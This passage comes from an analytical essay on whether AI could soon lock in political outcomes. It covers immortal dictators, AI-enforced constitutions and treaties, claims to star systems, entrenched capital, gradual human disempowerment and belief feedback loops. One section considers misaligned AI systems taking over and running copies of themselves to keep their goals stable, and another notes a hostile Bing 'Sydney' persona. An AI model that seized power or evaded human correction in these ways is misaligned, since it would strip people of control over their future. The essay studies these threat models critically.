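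Ending ageing might not, on its own, keep dictators in power much longer. Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, used historical records of political leaders to estimate how long dictators would rule if they didn't age. *AGI and Lock-in* reports his estimate as only about four more years on average. He told Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*, that dictators ruled for about 12 years on average to begin with, and that most fall to the dangerous people around them. Caplan had said on the same podcast that a Stalin who never aged would have had an 80 per cent chance of still ruling Russia.

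Sandberg's estimate describes a world in which dictators still depend on human generals. If, for simplicity, a dictator faces the same risk of losing power every year, an average rule of 12 years implies an annual risk of about 8.3 per cent. Without ageing, the average rises to 16 years and the risk falls to 6.25 per cent, so ageing accounts for only about 2.1 percentage points. If AI removed every risk except ageing, the average rule would be 48 years, and if it also removed ageing, the rule would never end. Ending ageing seems to matter little in the historical data because something else usually removes the dictator first.

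An average can also hide a few extreme cases. If the average reign of 100 dictators rose from 12 years to 16, that could mean four more years for each of them or 400 more years for one. The longest reigns matter most for lock-in, and ageing probably matters most in those cases. Personalist rulers hold power themselves instead of through a party or an army. A researcher told Meduza (2023) that once such rulers have been in office for 20 years, death becomes the main way they leave. The average age of dictators has also risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, according to the political scientist Jacob Nyrup.

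An autocrat's death in office usually leaves the regime in place. *What happens when ailing dictators die?*, by Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor in Good Authority, covers all 79 autocrats who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012. It reports that the same group was still in power a year later in 87 per cent of cases, compared with 43 per cent when a leader left in some other way. Part of the difference comes from which leaders die in office. Those who did had ruled for an average of 16 years, so most had already dealt with their rivals. A coup, by contrast, is a sign that a regime is already in trouble.

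But a regime can survive while its values change. The Communist parties of the Soviet Union and China stayed in power after Stalin and Mao died, but their ideology changed. Finnveden and colleagues cite Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in both countries. If he is right, ending death would do more to preserve rulers' values than to keep their regimes in power, and the early lock-in objection is mainly about values.

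### Immortal rulers, designed successors and people who can't change their minds

MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training an AI system to imitate him closely. Stalin could then have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself, and without outside interference the regime might have lasted indefinitely.

Finnveden and colleagues point out a weakness in this example when they discuss human brain emulations. Many human desires are about oneself, so each copy of Stalin would want power for itself. A government of such copies would be full of the rivals who usually bring dictators down. Its founder would do better with AI systems that cared about the regime and had no ambitions of their own, which again requires alignment.

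Rulers who don't want to live for ever could design their successors. Parents and teachers have never been able to pass on their values exactly, but MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems with goals chosen by their makers. A dictator might then need little surveillance, because his subjects would sincerely support him.

The same power could make values permanent in a free society. Some scientists think their fields advance mainly because older researchers die and younger ones replace them. If moral progress also depends on new people who aren't too attached to old views, a generation that gave all its successors its own opinions could end that progress without meaning to.

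MacAskill also thinks people may become able to edit their own beliefs and desires. A believer could make himself so certain of his religion that no evidence would change his mind. Someone could also adopt a desire that protects itself, such as a desire to obey a teacher and to keep wanting to obey. Social pressure might spread the practice if people had to show they had made themselves unable to hold some hated view.

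Hanson points out that individuals change their values during their own lives. Rulers who edited themselves to keep their values fixed would avoid this, but they would have to choose to do so, and a person with absolute power has less need than anyone to prove his loyalty that way.

### What happens if alignment fails

Finnveden and colleagues admit that alignment may still be unsolved when AGI comes into wide use. They argue that misaligned AI systems would then probably end up ruling, instead of human governments continuing to rise and fall.

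It is unclear whether those systems would have stable values, and Finnveden and colleagues leave the question aside. An AI system that had taken over could store copies of itself and have them check one another, just as a human government's systems could. It could also avoid having to align a new design by running exact copies of itself. But if it wanted more capable successors, it would have to solve the alignment problem that its makers had failed to solve. Several systems with different goals might also take over together and continue to compete.

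The foundation's staff would be too late in any of these cases, even if the AI rulers' values kept changing for a million years. So if alignment fails, the objection requires only that AI systems take over soon after they arrive and that people can't reverse it. Someone who expects this has a serious reason to doubt the value of later safety work, whether or not AI could make institutions stable.

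The easier version of alignment is easier partly because an institution that already dominates the world can use slow and expensive AI systems. A government still in a close race can't, so it must either win with human soldiers and less reliable AI or solve the harder version first. If it wins first and does the alignment work afterwards, its rule will depend in the meantime on people who can still refuse orders, and the foundation's auditors might still be able to influence them.

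### Moral reflection and the desire for permanence

Finnveden and colleagues accept that anyone who thought about ethics for long enough might come to similar conclusions. If so, it would matter less who gains control. Institutions willing to do philosophy would end up behaving alike, and only those that refused could keep different values permanently. Finnveden and colleagues hope that few would refuse.

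However, an institution that guards against drift may treat a change of mind as a fault. Suppose its experienced systems conclude after a century of study that a founding principle was wrong, and restarted copies of the original systems disagree. Comparing the two shows that the values have changed, but not whether the later systems have been corrupted or have learned something. The founders therefore have to decide in advance which changes they would accept. Founders who are sure they are right have the greatest need to be able to change their minds, but they may decide to accept no changes.

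Finnveden and colleagues give several reasons why some rulers would want permanence if it were possible, though others may not. A society with advanced AI could be so rich that its people would barely miss what they gave up for stability. AI might also make political change much faster. If wars and revolutions came 100 times as often, a ruler who expected to live another 30 years would face as many as now occur in 3,000 years. To survive them all, he would need to build a remarkably stable government, and making it last much longer might then take little extra effort. If medicine also ended ageing, self-interest alone would give him a reason to do so.

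These are better reasons for a ruler to keep power than to make his values permanent. A ruler who wants to stay in charge also wants to be free to change his policies. To make his values permanent, he would have to build AI systems more powerful than himself that kept enforcing today's goals after he had changed his mind. Frantz and Kendall-Taylor note that most autocrats avoid naming a successor, because a successor could gather supporters and remove the autocrat early. A ruler with that fear has at least as much reason to fear an army that obeys his constitution instead of him.

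Finnveden and colleagues concede that almost nobody may want to build an institution with goals they couldn't later change. Groups have a stronger reason to do so than individuals, because members who distrust one another may prefer fixed rules to leaving any one member in control. A movement that expects to lose power may also want to bind its successors. But if most rulers keep their freedom to change course, the foundation's staff can still try to persuade those they can reach.

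### Fixing values, or fixing a way to revise them

An institution can be very stable and still allow a lot of change. Suppose two world constitutions have equally loyal AI enforcers. Under one, the enforcers impose a particular religion forever. Under the other, they hold free elections every five years, protect the opposition, and carry out whatever laws the winners pass. Nobody can overthrow either government. But the second constitution fixes only a procedure, so a campaigner who wins over the voters in year 900 can change the laws in year 901.

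Finnveden and colleagues think it could be good to build institutions that resist all change except through a few processes people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. The same restarts, resets and supervision would protect those processes. MacAskill likewise counts a method for revising one's values as part of those values, and he told Wiblin in February 2026 that locking in today's best guesses could preserve mistakes nobody has noticed yet.

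If only the procedure is fixed, the objection is much weaker, because later work can still change the outcome. The foundation's alignment researchers could persuade voters in year 50 to adopt a better method, and its auditors could check that the enforcers installed it.

The details of a procedure could still decide its result. Suppose 40 million of 100 million voters support one party. If the party creates 21 million digital people who have the right to vote and are certain to agree with it, it will have 61 million votes out of 121 million. The elections would still be free, but the party would never lose one as long as it could keep creating voters. A constitution meant to stay open to revision would therefore need rules about who may create new minds, what their makers may build into them, and when they get the vote.

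A voting procedure meant to keep the future open for very long would also need at least one rule that voters can't change, a ban on ending elections. If elections are held every five years and each carries a 0.1 per cent chance that the winners end elections for good, the procedure has an 82 per cent chance of surviving for 1,000 years but only a 14 per cent chance of surviving for 10,000. Finnveden and colleagues argue more generally that if a society has some fixed chance each year of entering a state it can't leave, it will eventually enter one.

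A rule that protects elections can be much narrower than a list of approved values, but people could still get it wrong. If the rule defined a voter as a living human being, its enforcers might exclude every digital mind forever. Letting a large majority amend the definition after several years of debate could reduce that danger, but each such exception would also give a determined government another way to end the elections.

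## How the outcome could become fixed without a single winner

The early lock-in objection could still hold even if no country or company comes to dominate the world. Rivals would press one another to change, but this keeps the future open only while they can still take something from one another. A slow transition would give people time to correct mistakes, but that helps only if they still have the power to do so. Both conditions could fail without a single winner.

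### Borders that nobody can move

Under defence-dominance, holding territory is much easier than conquering it. MacAskill argues in his Forethought essay that if technology favoured defenders strongly enough, even weak states could keep their territory. Conquest, which has replaced one kind of government with another throughout history, would then stop doing so.

Defenders have had this kind of advantage before, behind castle walls and in trenches, and attackers eventually found ways round it. MacAskill thinks the advantage could last if society runs out of major inventions while defenders still have it, because no later weapon would then overcome it. Nobody knows whether defenders will have the advantage at that point. If attackers have it instead, a balance between rivals would be unlikely to last.

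A democracy that nobody could invade could still change its laws after every election, so secure borders alone would not fix how a country is governed. But they would let a government use AI to make its constitution permanent without worrying that a more inventive neighbour would overtake and conquer it. If governments did this one by one, the whole world could become fixed.

Suppose three blocs hold 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the world's resources, and the largest freezes its constitution. Each of the others has a 10 per cent chance per decade of doing the same. After 50 years, governments that can still change would hold, on average, about 30 per cent of the world's resources, and after 200 years about 6 per cent. Later safety work would gradually lose value without anyone taking over. People in the open blocs might slow this down by spreading ideas into the frozen bloc, even if armies couldn't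 cross its borders, unless its AI systems blocked those ideas.

### Treaties that neither side can break

Rivals with secure borders might still waste a lot of money on trade wars and armies. MacAskill suggests that two countries could agree on a treaty and build it into all their military and police AI systems, so that neither government could order its forces to violate it. He thinks both sides would probably want some treaties of this kind, though not necessarily permanent ones.

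Each side would first need proof that the other's systems were loyal to the treaty. MacAskill expects this to depend on progress in interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model. Inspectors would also have to be confident that neither side had secretly built other systems, which is a separate and possibly harder problem.

Once such a treaty was in force, a bloc that grew stronger could no longer get better terms by threatening to leave. The original bargain could therefore long outlast the balance of power that produced it.

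The two governments could still change the treaty together, but they might rarely want the same change at the same time. Suppose each independently has a 10 per cent chance in any decade of being willing to accept a particular amendment. One government would take about 100 years on average to become willing. It would take about 1,000 years on average for both to be willing in the same decade, and about 10,000 years if a third government had also signed. Real negotiations might go much faster, because governments can trade concessions.

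A lot therefore depends on what happens when the parties can't agree. If the treaty continues until everyone agrees to amend it, it stays in force when they disagree, but if it expires after 30 years unless everyone renews it, it lapses and the governments can choose again. The foundation's negotiators could make the future much easier to change just by getting an expiry date into the text.

### Claims to other stars

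MacAskill thinks widespread settlement of space could also give defenders a lasting advantage. If nobody could take a star system from the people who settled it, the first division of the stars would shape the balance of power from then on, even if nobody intended to lock anything in. A first-come, first-served rule would favour whoever was most powerful at the time, and an auction would favour whoever was richest.

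He estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would be enough to send small spacecraft, at nearly the speed of light, to every star system in the Milky Way and all the galaxies outside it. The craft would carry an AGI and tiny robots that could build an industrial base. His bibliography includes *Eternity in six hours* (2013), a paper by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg on how intelligent life could spread between galaxies.

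A rough calculation for the Milky Way gives a similar answer. A craft of mass m has kinetic energy (γ − 1)mc², where c is the speed of light and γ is about 7.1 at 99 per cent of that speed. For a one-kilogram craft, that is 5.5 × 10¹⁷ joules. Sending one to each of 200 billion stars would take about 1.1 × 10²⁹ joules, which the Sun gives off in just under five minutes. The total excludes energy wasted at launch and any energy the craft need to slow down.

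Collecting that energy is the hard part. Humanity uses roughly 20 trillion watts, and powering the launches at that rate would take about 170 million years. Finishing them in ten years would take about 2,000 times as much power as the Earth receives from the Sun. MacAskill thinks widespread settlement could become possible surprisingly soon after an intelligence explosion, but someone would first have to build enormous solar collectors in space, and rivals would probably notice.

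The first to launch might not be the first to arrive, either. Suppose one country sends its craft at 99 per cent of the speed of light, and a rival launches a year later at 99.9 per cent. The rival uses about 3.5 times as much energy per craft and arrives first at every star more than about 110 light-years away, which is nearly all of them. An early launch secures distant stars only if the craft already travel close to the highest speed anyone will ever reach.

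Settlers also might not be able to hold what they reached. They could defend themselves with a whole star's energy, while attackers would have only what they brought. But an attack launched from ten light-years away at 99 per cent of the speed of light would arrive just 37 days after the settlers could first see its launch. MacAskill assumes that defenders would have the advantage and doesn't try to prove it.

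Governments could prevent a scramble by agreeing beforehand to delay settlement or to treat early claims as provisional, but reversing a scramble afterwards would be much harder. Still, the spacecraft MacAskill describes would build radio telescopes to receive further instructions from home, so the launch could determine who owned a star system long before anyone decided what to do with it. Later work might influence those decisions if the owners were willing to listen.

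### When money no longer needs workers

People who already own a lot could also become much harder to displace on Earth, even if nobody signs a treaty or plans to fix the future. Today, money is an unreliable way to get the best work. Investors often can't tell which researcher is brilliant, they can't hire copies of the same person, and talented people may care more about a project than about pay. The Wright brothers, who ran a bicycle shop, beat Samuel Langley to piloted powered flight even though he had far more money.

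If AI could do almost any job better and more cheaply than a person, an investor could run a thousand copies of the best researcher, and none of them would leave to start a competing company. People without capital would lose most of their bargaining power, because strikes would cost employers little. A government could keep its army and economy strong without educating its citizens or worrying about their support.

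The process could then sustain itself, because capital would buy AI labour, which would earn more capital. If all owners reinvest at the same rate, a family with a thousandth of the world's capital will still have a thousandth a century later, and a family with no capital or wages will still have nothing. A universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, might make the second family very comfortable but would give it little influence unless the payment was large enough to buy a significant share of the capital. The historian Walter Scheidel argues in *The Great Leveler* (2017) that large falls in inequality have come from total war, revolution, state collapse and pandemics, which makes peaceful redistribution look unlikely.

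One reply is that upheaval tends to displace established owners. The English landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution. OpenAI overtook Google, even though Google had more money, data and computing power. Google's researchers had also invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models. If labour becomes cheap, the most valuable assets may be energy, land or something else that today's richest people don't own.

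These examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because the newcomers won with talent that money couldn't easily buy. If AI makes it possible to buy that talent, future incumbents may be more secure than past ones. The reply gives more reason to think that particular owners may lose their places than that people without capital could take them.

Differences in saving would also slowly change who was richest. If two families start with equal wealth, and one's grows by 5 per cent a year while the other's grows by 4 per cent, the first will be 2.6 times as rich as the second after 100 years and about 14,000 times as rich after 1,000. So even in a world run entirely by owners of capital, the ranking wouldn't stay the same for ever, although the people with nothing would stay at the bottom.

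The more serious reply is that economic entrenchment lasts only as long as the political order that enforces property rights. Governments can tax capital, confiscate it or give everyone a share, and voters can make them do so as long as elections still matter.

### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Elections might matter less and less even if nobody abolished them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that the economy, culture and the state serve people reasonably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. These systems also need people to function, which creates an incentive to keep people alive, skilled and fairly cooperative. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always held.

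In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and for more than a century roughly 60 per cent of national output has been paid to workers. Companies mostly make what people want because people earn the money that buys it. If AI systems do the work, people no longer earn that money. Companies that insist on human decisions may lose to companies that don't, and workers may stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which makes replacing them even more attractive.

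Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise at first and then collapse before AI can do every task. If they are right, the rising wages that Derek Thompson pointed to could occur in a gradual transition that goes well or early in one that doesn't.

Culture has depended on people in a similar way. An ideology that ruined its followers usually lost ground when their communities failed, which limited its damage. AI systems could create and spread ideas without needing healthy human followers. A small early example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. News stories and social media posts about Sydney entered later training data, and models from other companies could imitate it after a few lines of prompting.

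States have needed their citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by AI profits to a rentier state, which gets most of its income from a source such as oil and so depends less on its citizens. AI police and soldiers would reduce that dependence further, for the same reason they would make a coup easier.

Attempts to fix one of these problems can make another worse. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone a generous income. This would replace lost wages, but it would leave people dependent on a government that no longer needed them. Companies could also use their profits to lobby for rules that let them replace more people. People as a whole could lose control even if every AI system did what its owner asked, so the foundation's doctoral students could succeed completely and still not prevent it.

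The comparison with rentier states is the best historical evidence for the argument. A commenter in LessWrong's discussion of *gradual disempowerment* picked it out as one of the few concrete examples and wanted more. But Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, which suggests that institutions built before the money arrives can survive it. This supports doing governance work early, but it is also a reason to doubt that AI profits would have the same effect everywhere.

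*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, suggests how the loss of influence might begin. People will probably have to compete with others who use AI assistants before they have to compete with autonomous AI. If teams of people and assistants win because they are efficient, but their work reflects the human members' values poorly, important work could drift away from what people want while people still do part of it. The study distinguishes this from the more permanent and pervasive loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe, so patterns in today's conversations don't show that the larger process has started.

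*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) tries to explain why people couldn't reverse the process. It argues that selective outrage makes public debate look inefficient, so institutions hand more decisions to AI. People then lose the skills they would need to challenge those decisions, which makes the arrangement irreversible. The last step is doubtful because people can relearn a skill, perhaps with an AI tutor, unless somebody stops them or they no longer want to.

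### Whether people would fight back

A slow loss of influence should be easier to notice and correct than a coup. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a post on the Alignment Forum, asks why people couldn't deal with each problem as it appeared. It also questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad, since people are often selfish and incompetent, and well-aligned AI might give them more effective control over what happens.

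That second point depends on whether people can take the decisions back. A patient who lets a surgeon operate hasn't lost control in any worrying sense, because she can choose another surgeon next time. A country that couldn't run its hospitals, courts or army without one set of AI systems would find it much harder to take decisions back from them, even if they had served it well so far.

British tax officials still work in the name of a king who has almost no say over taxes, so formal authority can continue long after real power has gone. But people noticed the monarchy losing its power. Charles I fought a civil war and was beheaded, and James II lost his throne.

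Conflict of this kind is central to Jedlička's (2026) criticism of gradual scenarios in *Why do we need social singularity?* He argues that they describe feedback that increases the danger but leave out feedback that limits it. People interpret new technology, organise against it and sometimes riot. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers did the same in the 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike for protection against AI. Highly skilled workers like them may be better at organising than the machine-breakers were.

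He also expects China, the European Union and the United States to take different paths, because their laws and institutions already differ. He thinks fear of advanced AI could change politics before the technology arrives. He calls a large enough reaction a social singularity, meaning a break in social life caused by people's expectations of AI. A prediction that AI will take people's power away could then help prevent that loss by making them resist in time.

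Jedlička is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer that competition would wear down any resistance, and that protecting one part of society would put more strain on another. But they don't estimate how strong resistance would be, and the outcome depends heavily on that.

Suppose people lose 10 per cent of their remaining influence every year and win back 5 per cent of everything they have lost so far. Their influence falls to a third of its original level and stays there. Now suppose that the share they win back shrinks with their influence, so that people with half their original influence win back only 2.5 per cent of what they have lost. After 50 years they have about 4 per cent of their original influence left, and it keeps falling. If the share at full influence were 20 per cent instead of 5, their influence would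 settle at half its original level.

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate the disagreement over whether people could still resist. Jedlička's historical examples involve people who could still stop work or threaten the authorities. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which AI systems do the work and suppress unrest before it spreads, so people might lose the means to resist. Evidence from earlier protests can't settle whether that would happen.

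Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect, that his framework isn't a complete predictive model, and that the future might follow a gradual scenario for a long time before a revolt interrupted it. He has good grounds for saying that a smooth decline isn't inevitable, but he also accepts that a government might suppress a revolt and permanently fix its society's path in doing so.

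Differences between countries may not help much if competition puts the cautious ones at a disadvantage. Kulveit and colleagues worry that a country that limits AI to protect its people's influence will fall behind one that doesn't. Defence-dominance could protect a frozen society, but it would also reduce this danger for a free one, which could accept being poorer without being conquered.

### Beliefs that AI repeats back to its users

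People's opinions might become fixed even if they keep their wealth and votes. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies a loop in which language models learn from people, influence their beliefs, and then learn from the people they have influenced.

Their mathematical model has N members, one AI adviser and N − 1 users, who all try to estimate the same unknown number. Each user takes measurements that contain random errors. The AI combines the users' estimates, giving each a weight of λ₁, and reports the result. Users then give the report a weight of λ₂ and combine it with their own measurements. They mistakenly treat the report as independent evidence, although it already contains their own earlier estimates.

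A belief passes from the users to the AI and back again, and each round trip multiplies its weight by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this product is 0.9, an early error has only 12 per cent of its original weight after 20 round trips, and new measurements gradually correct it. If it is 1.1, the error has 6.7 times its original weight, and the group becomes more and more certain of a wrong answer. With 100 users, the product exceeds 1 if λ₁ and λ₂, the two levels of trust, are both above about a tenth. Qiu and colleagues note that people probably trust large groups less, so a very large number of users wouldn't automatically push the product above 1.

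The theorem shows that the group almost never settles on exactly the right number, but it doesn't show how wrong the group will be. Even a very slight error counts as false. The lock-in also depends on continued trust. In the model's equations, if users halved their trust in the AI, the product would fall from 1.1 to 0.55, and old errors would lose 45 per cent of their weight on each round trip. The users' own measurements would then bring them back towards the truth.

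Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small OpenAI model played people with opinions. The copies discussed four topics from a Reddit debating forum, including whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round they consulted another copy. They believed it was an expert, but it only summarised the group's views. Over 200 rounds, opinions on every topic converged near one end of the scale.

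The simulation shows that such a loop can produce agreement among language models that follow instructions to trust an authority. Real people also talk to one another, notice when events contradict their beliefs and get tired of being told the same thing. The simulation didn't supply new evidence from outside the group, which people would need to escape a false belief.

To study real behaviour, Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and OpenAI's models over about a year. They extracted the concepts users mentioned, arranged them in a tree of related ideas, and measured how far apart the concepts typically were. Their main tests covered the 2.5 per cent of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

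If the hypothesis is right, users' concepts should become less diverse over time. This happened among GPT-4 users, but concepts became more diverse among GPT-3.5 users. The researchers also checked whether the trend changed suddenly when the website switched to a new version of a model. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches they could test, although other measures gave mixed results for one switch.

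They then followed the most active 1 per cent of users and controlled for differences such as language and how long someone had been using the site. All six measures of diversity pointed downwards after new versions appeared, but only two of the results were statistically significant, and neither was for the main measure.

Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early-stage and say they aren't certain why diversity dropped. New versions of the chatbot might have attracted different tasks, for example. People's chatbot messages are also a poor record of their beliefs, since someone who asks for help with a sermon may not be religious. A year of conversations can't show whether a belief will last for decades, let alone whether anyone could change it afterwards. Randomised experiments could at least establish whether the loop exists, and AI companies are in the best position to run them.

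### Hard to undo, or fixed for good

In 1846 the British Parliament passed a law that settled a long dispute between railway companies over how far apart rails should be. Changing the width later would have meant replacing track and trains across the country. Jedlička uses this as an example of path dependence, in which an early decision makes alternatives harder to adopt. People can still switch if they have a good enough reason. The United States had more than 20 incompatible widths before its Civil War, and a single standard later replaced them.

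Lock-in requires much more if it is to last as long as civilisation does. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that people have permanently lost their influence only if they have also permanently lost every realistic means of regaining it. Likewise, borders, property and beliefs are permanently fixed only if every realistic means of changing them has been permanently lost.

| Route | Evidence so far | What would have to be true for it to last |
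|---|---|---|
| Defence-dominance | Castles and trenches protected defenders for a time | Defence is ahead when major inventions end |
| AI-enforced treaties | Arguments about what future AI could do | Both sides can verify all relevant systems, and neither amendment nor expiry ends the treaty |
| Claims in space | Calculations of the energy needed | Settlers can hold a star system against any later arrival |
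| Entrenched capital | Inequality has rarely fallen peacefully | AI replaces most labour, and no later government redistributes wealth |
| Gradual loss of influence | Rentier states often respond less to citizens | People lose the means to resist and can't rebuild them |
| Shared beliefs | Mixed results from a year of conversations | People keep trusting AI whatever evidence they meet |

The evidence on capital and on the gradual loss of influence supports only ordinary path dependence. The history of defence-dominance does too, since attackers eventually caught up each time. The evidence on beliefs is weaker, because it doesn't yet establish that AI caused the changes. AI-enforced treaties and claims in space could be far more durable, but nobody has observed either, and the case that they would last rests on assumptions about future technology.

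An outcome that is only hard to reverse could still become permanent if entrenched owners used their time in control to build AI systems that enforced their position, a process MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". But they would have to do this deliberately, and until they did, other people could still vote to tax them, refuse to let the owners' AI systems run the police, or insist that any new constitution include a way to amend it.

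## How much time there is between arrival and a fixed outcome

The foundation's treaty takes effect in year ten, five years after AI begins to remake the economy. A critic who calls the treaty useless has to believe that the outcome will probably become fixed within those five years. Three periods affect how likely that is: how long it takes someone to gain overwhelming power, how long it takes to build AI institutions that stay loyal and keep their goals, and how long rivals and new inventions can still upset the result. The last period ends when settlers hold the reachable stars or nobody has any major inventions left to make.

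Different routes to lock-in have different requirements, which affect how long they take. A world government needs power and reliable institutions, but it doesn't have to wait until inventors and settlers can no longer challenge it, because it could hold them back itself. Rivals that freeze their borders don't need power over one another, but they do need loyal AI systems and a defence that no later weapon will beat. If AI systems take over from humans, safety work is too late once they gain power.

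If a route to a fixed outcome depends on two conditions, the outcome isn't fixed until both are met. Suppose a country could dominate the world two years after transformative AI arrives, but would need twelve years from arrival to build institutions it can rely on. For the ten years in between, its rule would depend on people who can refuse orders and on AI systems that may fail. If two conditions are independent and each has a 50 per cent chance of being met within five years, the chance that both are met in that time is 25 per cent. But the same burst of AI progress might drive both, and if they were always met at the same time, the chance would be 50 per cent.

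Outsiders may lose their influence sooner than that. Once the hegemon has secured power, its own advisers might still change its plans for years, while the foundation no longer has any influence. A regime that reaches MacAskill's escape velocity also doesn't need perfect institutions at first. The critic's case is therefore strongest if the hegemon gains power very quickly and its regime becomes roughly reliable soon after.

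### A century of progress in ten years

All three clocks would run faster if technology advanced faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that once AI can do research as well as people, a century's worth of technological progress will probably follow in less than ten years.

MacAskill and Moorhouse start from growth rates. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. AI companies have been using 4.5 times as much computing power in their largest training runs each year, and better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result to a third each year. The computing power needed to run a model of a given ability falls to about a tenth each year, while the computing power available for running models grows 2.5-fold. The number of AI researchers of a given ability that the world could run therefore grows about 25-fold a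 year. MacAskill and Moorhouse project two cases for the ten years after AI's research effort matches humanity's.

| Yearly growth | Recent trend | Cautious case | Fast case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | 4.5 times | none | 2 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 3 times | 2.5 times | 5 times |
| Computing power for running models | 2.5 times | 2 times | 2.5 times |
| AI research effort | at least 25 times | 5 times | 25 times |
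| Total rise in AI research effort over ten years | | 10 million times | 100 trillion times |

In the cautious case, power shortages have already stopped training runs from growing, and AI doesn't set off a self-sustaining loop of software improvements. They think such a loop is about as likely as not.

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate technological progress from research effort using a standard growth model, in which technology's growth rate is αS^0.75 × A^−2.4. S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. The exponent 0.75 allows for researchers duplicating one another's work, and −2.4 for discoveries becoming harder to make. If effort grows by 4 per cent a year, technology eventually grows by 0.75 × 4 ÷ 2.4 = 1.25 per cent a year. Ten times that pace for ten years would take roughly a 600-fold rise in effort. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold because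 AI researchers would still have to wait for experiments and equipment. Even in the cautious case, the rise in research effort is a thousand times larger than this requirement.

This margin depends on extra thinking continuing to speed up progress. In a footnote, they consider a different formula, credited to the economist Phil Trammell, for a world where additional researchers soon have almost nothing useful to do except wait for experiments that have to happen one after another. A 10-million-fold rise in effort then speeds up progress only about 13-fold, even before allowing for discoveries getting harder, and they admit that the case for a century in a decade is no longer clear. They also allow for a lag of a few years before more research leads to faster progress.

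Settling space would take a much larger industrial base as well as better designs. Sending a one-kilogram craft to every star in the Milky Way within ten years would take about 17 million times as much power as humanity now uses, so power supply would have to double 24 times. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that automated factories might double in number every 2.5 years at today's construction speeds, in which case 24 doublings would take 60 years. They also calculate that a $100,000 robot could earn back its price in under six months. If robots doubled in number every six months and power supply kept up, 24 doublings would take 12 years. Fruit flies can double their mass in less than a week, and at that rate 24 doublings would take under six months. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the flies to show what biology allows and don't predict that industry will match them. Claiming only the nearest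 stars would take far less power, so the first claims could come much earlier than these estimates.

### Thirty years of work in three

Suppose it would take 30 years at today's pace to build AI institutions that could govern a country reliably without human help. At ten times the pace it would take three, and the foundation's treaty would come two years too late. These durations are invented, and the steps wouldn't all speed up equally.

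| Step | Today's pace | Everything ten times as fast | Uneven speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing the systems | 12 years | 1.2 years | 1.2 years |
| Testing them in real use | 8 years | 0.8 years | 2 years |
| Building data centres and robots | 5 years | 0.5 years | 2 years |
| Passing laws and transferring authority | 5 years | 0.5 years | 5 years |
| Total | 30 years | 3 years | 10.2 years |

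With the uneven speed-up, the treaty takes effect about five years before the institutions are ready, and politics accounts for half of the remaining time.

AI would greatly speed up some political work. It could draft a treaty, search it for loopholes and look for trades both sides would accept. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI negotiators could exchange their governments' secrets, agree on a deal, and then forget everything except the deal.

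Votes and legal deadlines are harder to speed up. The US Food and Drug Administration had to announce its advisory meeting on the first Covid vaccine at least 15 days in advance, and held it almost a month after the trial results. Faster science wouldn't have shortened the notice period. Elections come on fixed dates, courts give both sides time to reply, and replacing the head of a company can take months. A parliament can shorten many of these steps in an emergency, but then people have less time to object.

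Haste would also make some decisions worse. At ten times the pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought the Americans would have chosen a much riskier course if they had needed to decide within 24 hours.

Slow procedures protect the future only while rulers have to follow them. A president who seizes power illegally could skip the last step in the table and would then need 5.2 years instead of 10.2. The treaty would take effect only about two months before his institutions were ready. The foundation's negotiators can't skip ratification, because an unratified treaty wouldn't bind anybody.

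### What can wait for better AI

MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the idea that people can leave everything except alignment to superintelligent AI, though they agree that some work can wait. For example, if AI will soon be much better at finding new drugs, there is little point in spending much more now to search for them by hand.

Preventing a seizure of power can't be left until superintelligence arrives, because the seizure may happen before then. A small group could use AI well short of superintelligence to take over a country. It would then control the more capable systems that came later, so nobody else could use them to restore the balance of power. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this danger would probably come earlier than a takeover by AI itself, because it would be easier for AI systems to seize power with help from people who already had some.

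An early agreement to delay space settlement would let governments wait until they had better advice before deciding who owns distant stars. Such agreements can last, since the Outer Space Treaty has stayed effectively unchanged for nearly 60 years.

An agreement to share power is easiest to reach before anyone knows who will win the AI race. While the outcome is uncertain, the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power to a 20 per cent chance of having all of it. Once one of them has won, it no longer has that reason to share. The foundation's negotiators should therefore try to get both governments to commit to sharing power well before arrival, though they could leave technical rules on inspection until afterwards. The chance to make that bargain could disappear even if the long-run future was not fixed for another century.

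Early work can also make AI useful sooner. For example, a government could change its purchasing and data-privacy rules now so that its officials can use the best systems in a crisis. If AI progresses fast enough, having that help even a few months sooner could make a large difference.

### Whether AI progress is feeding itself

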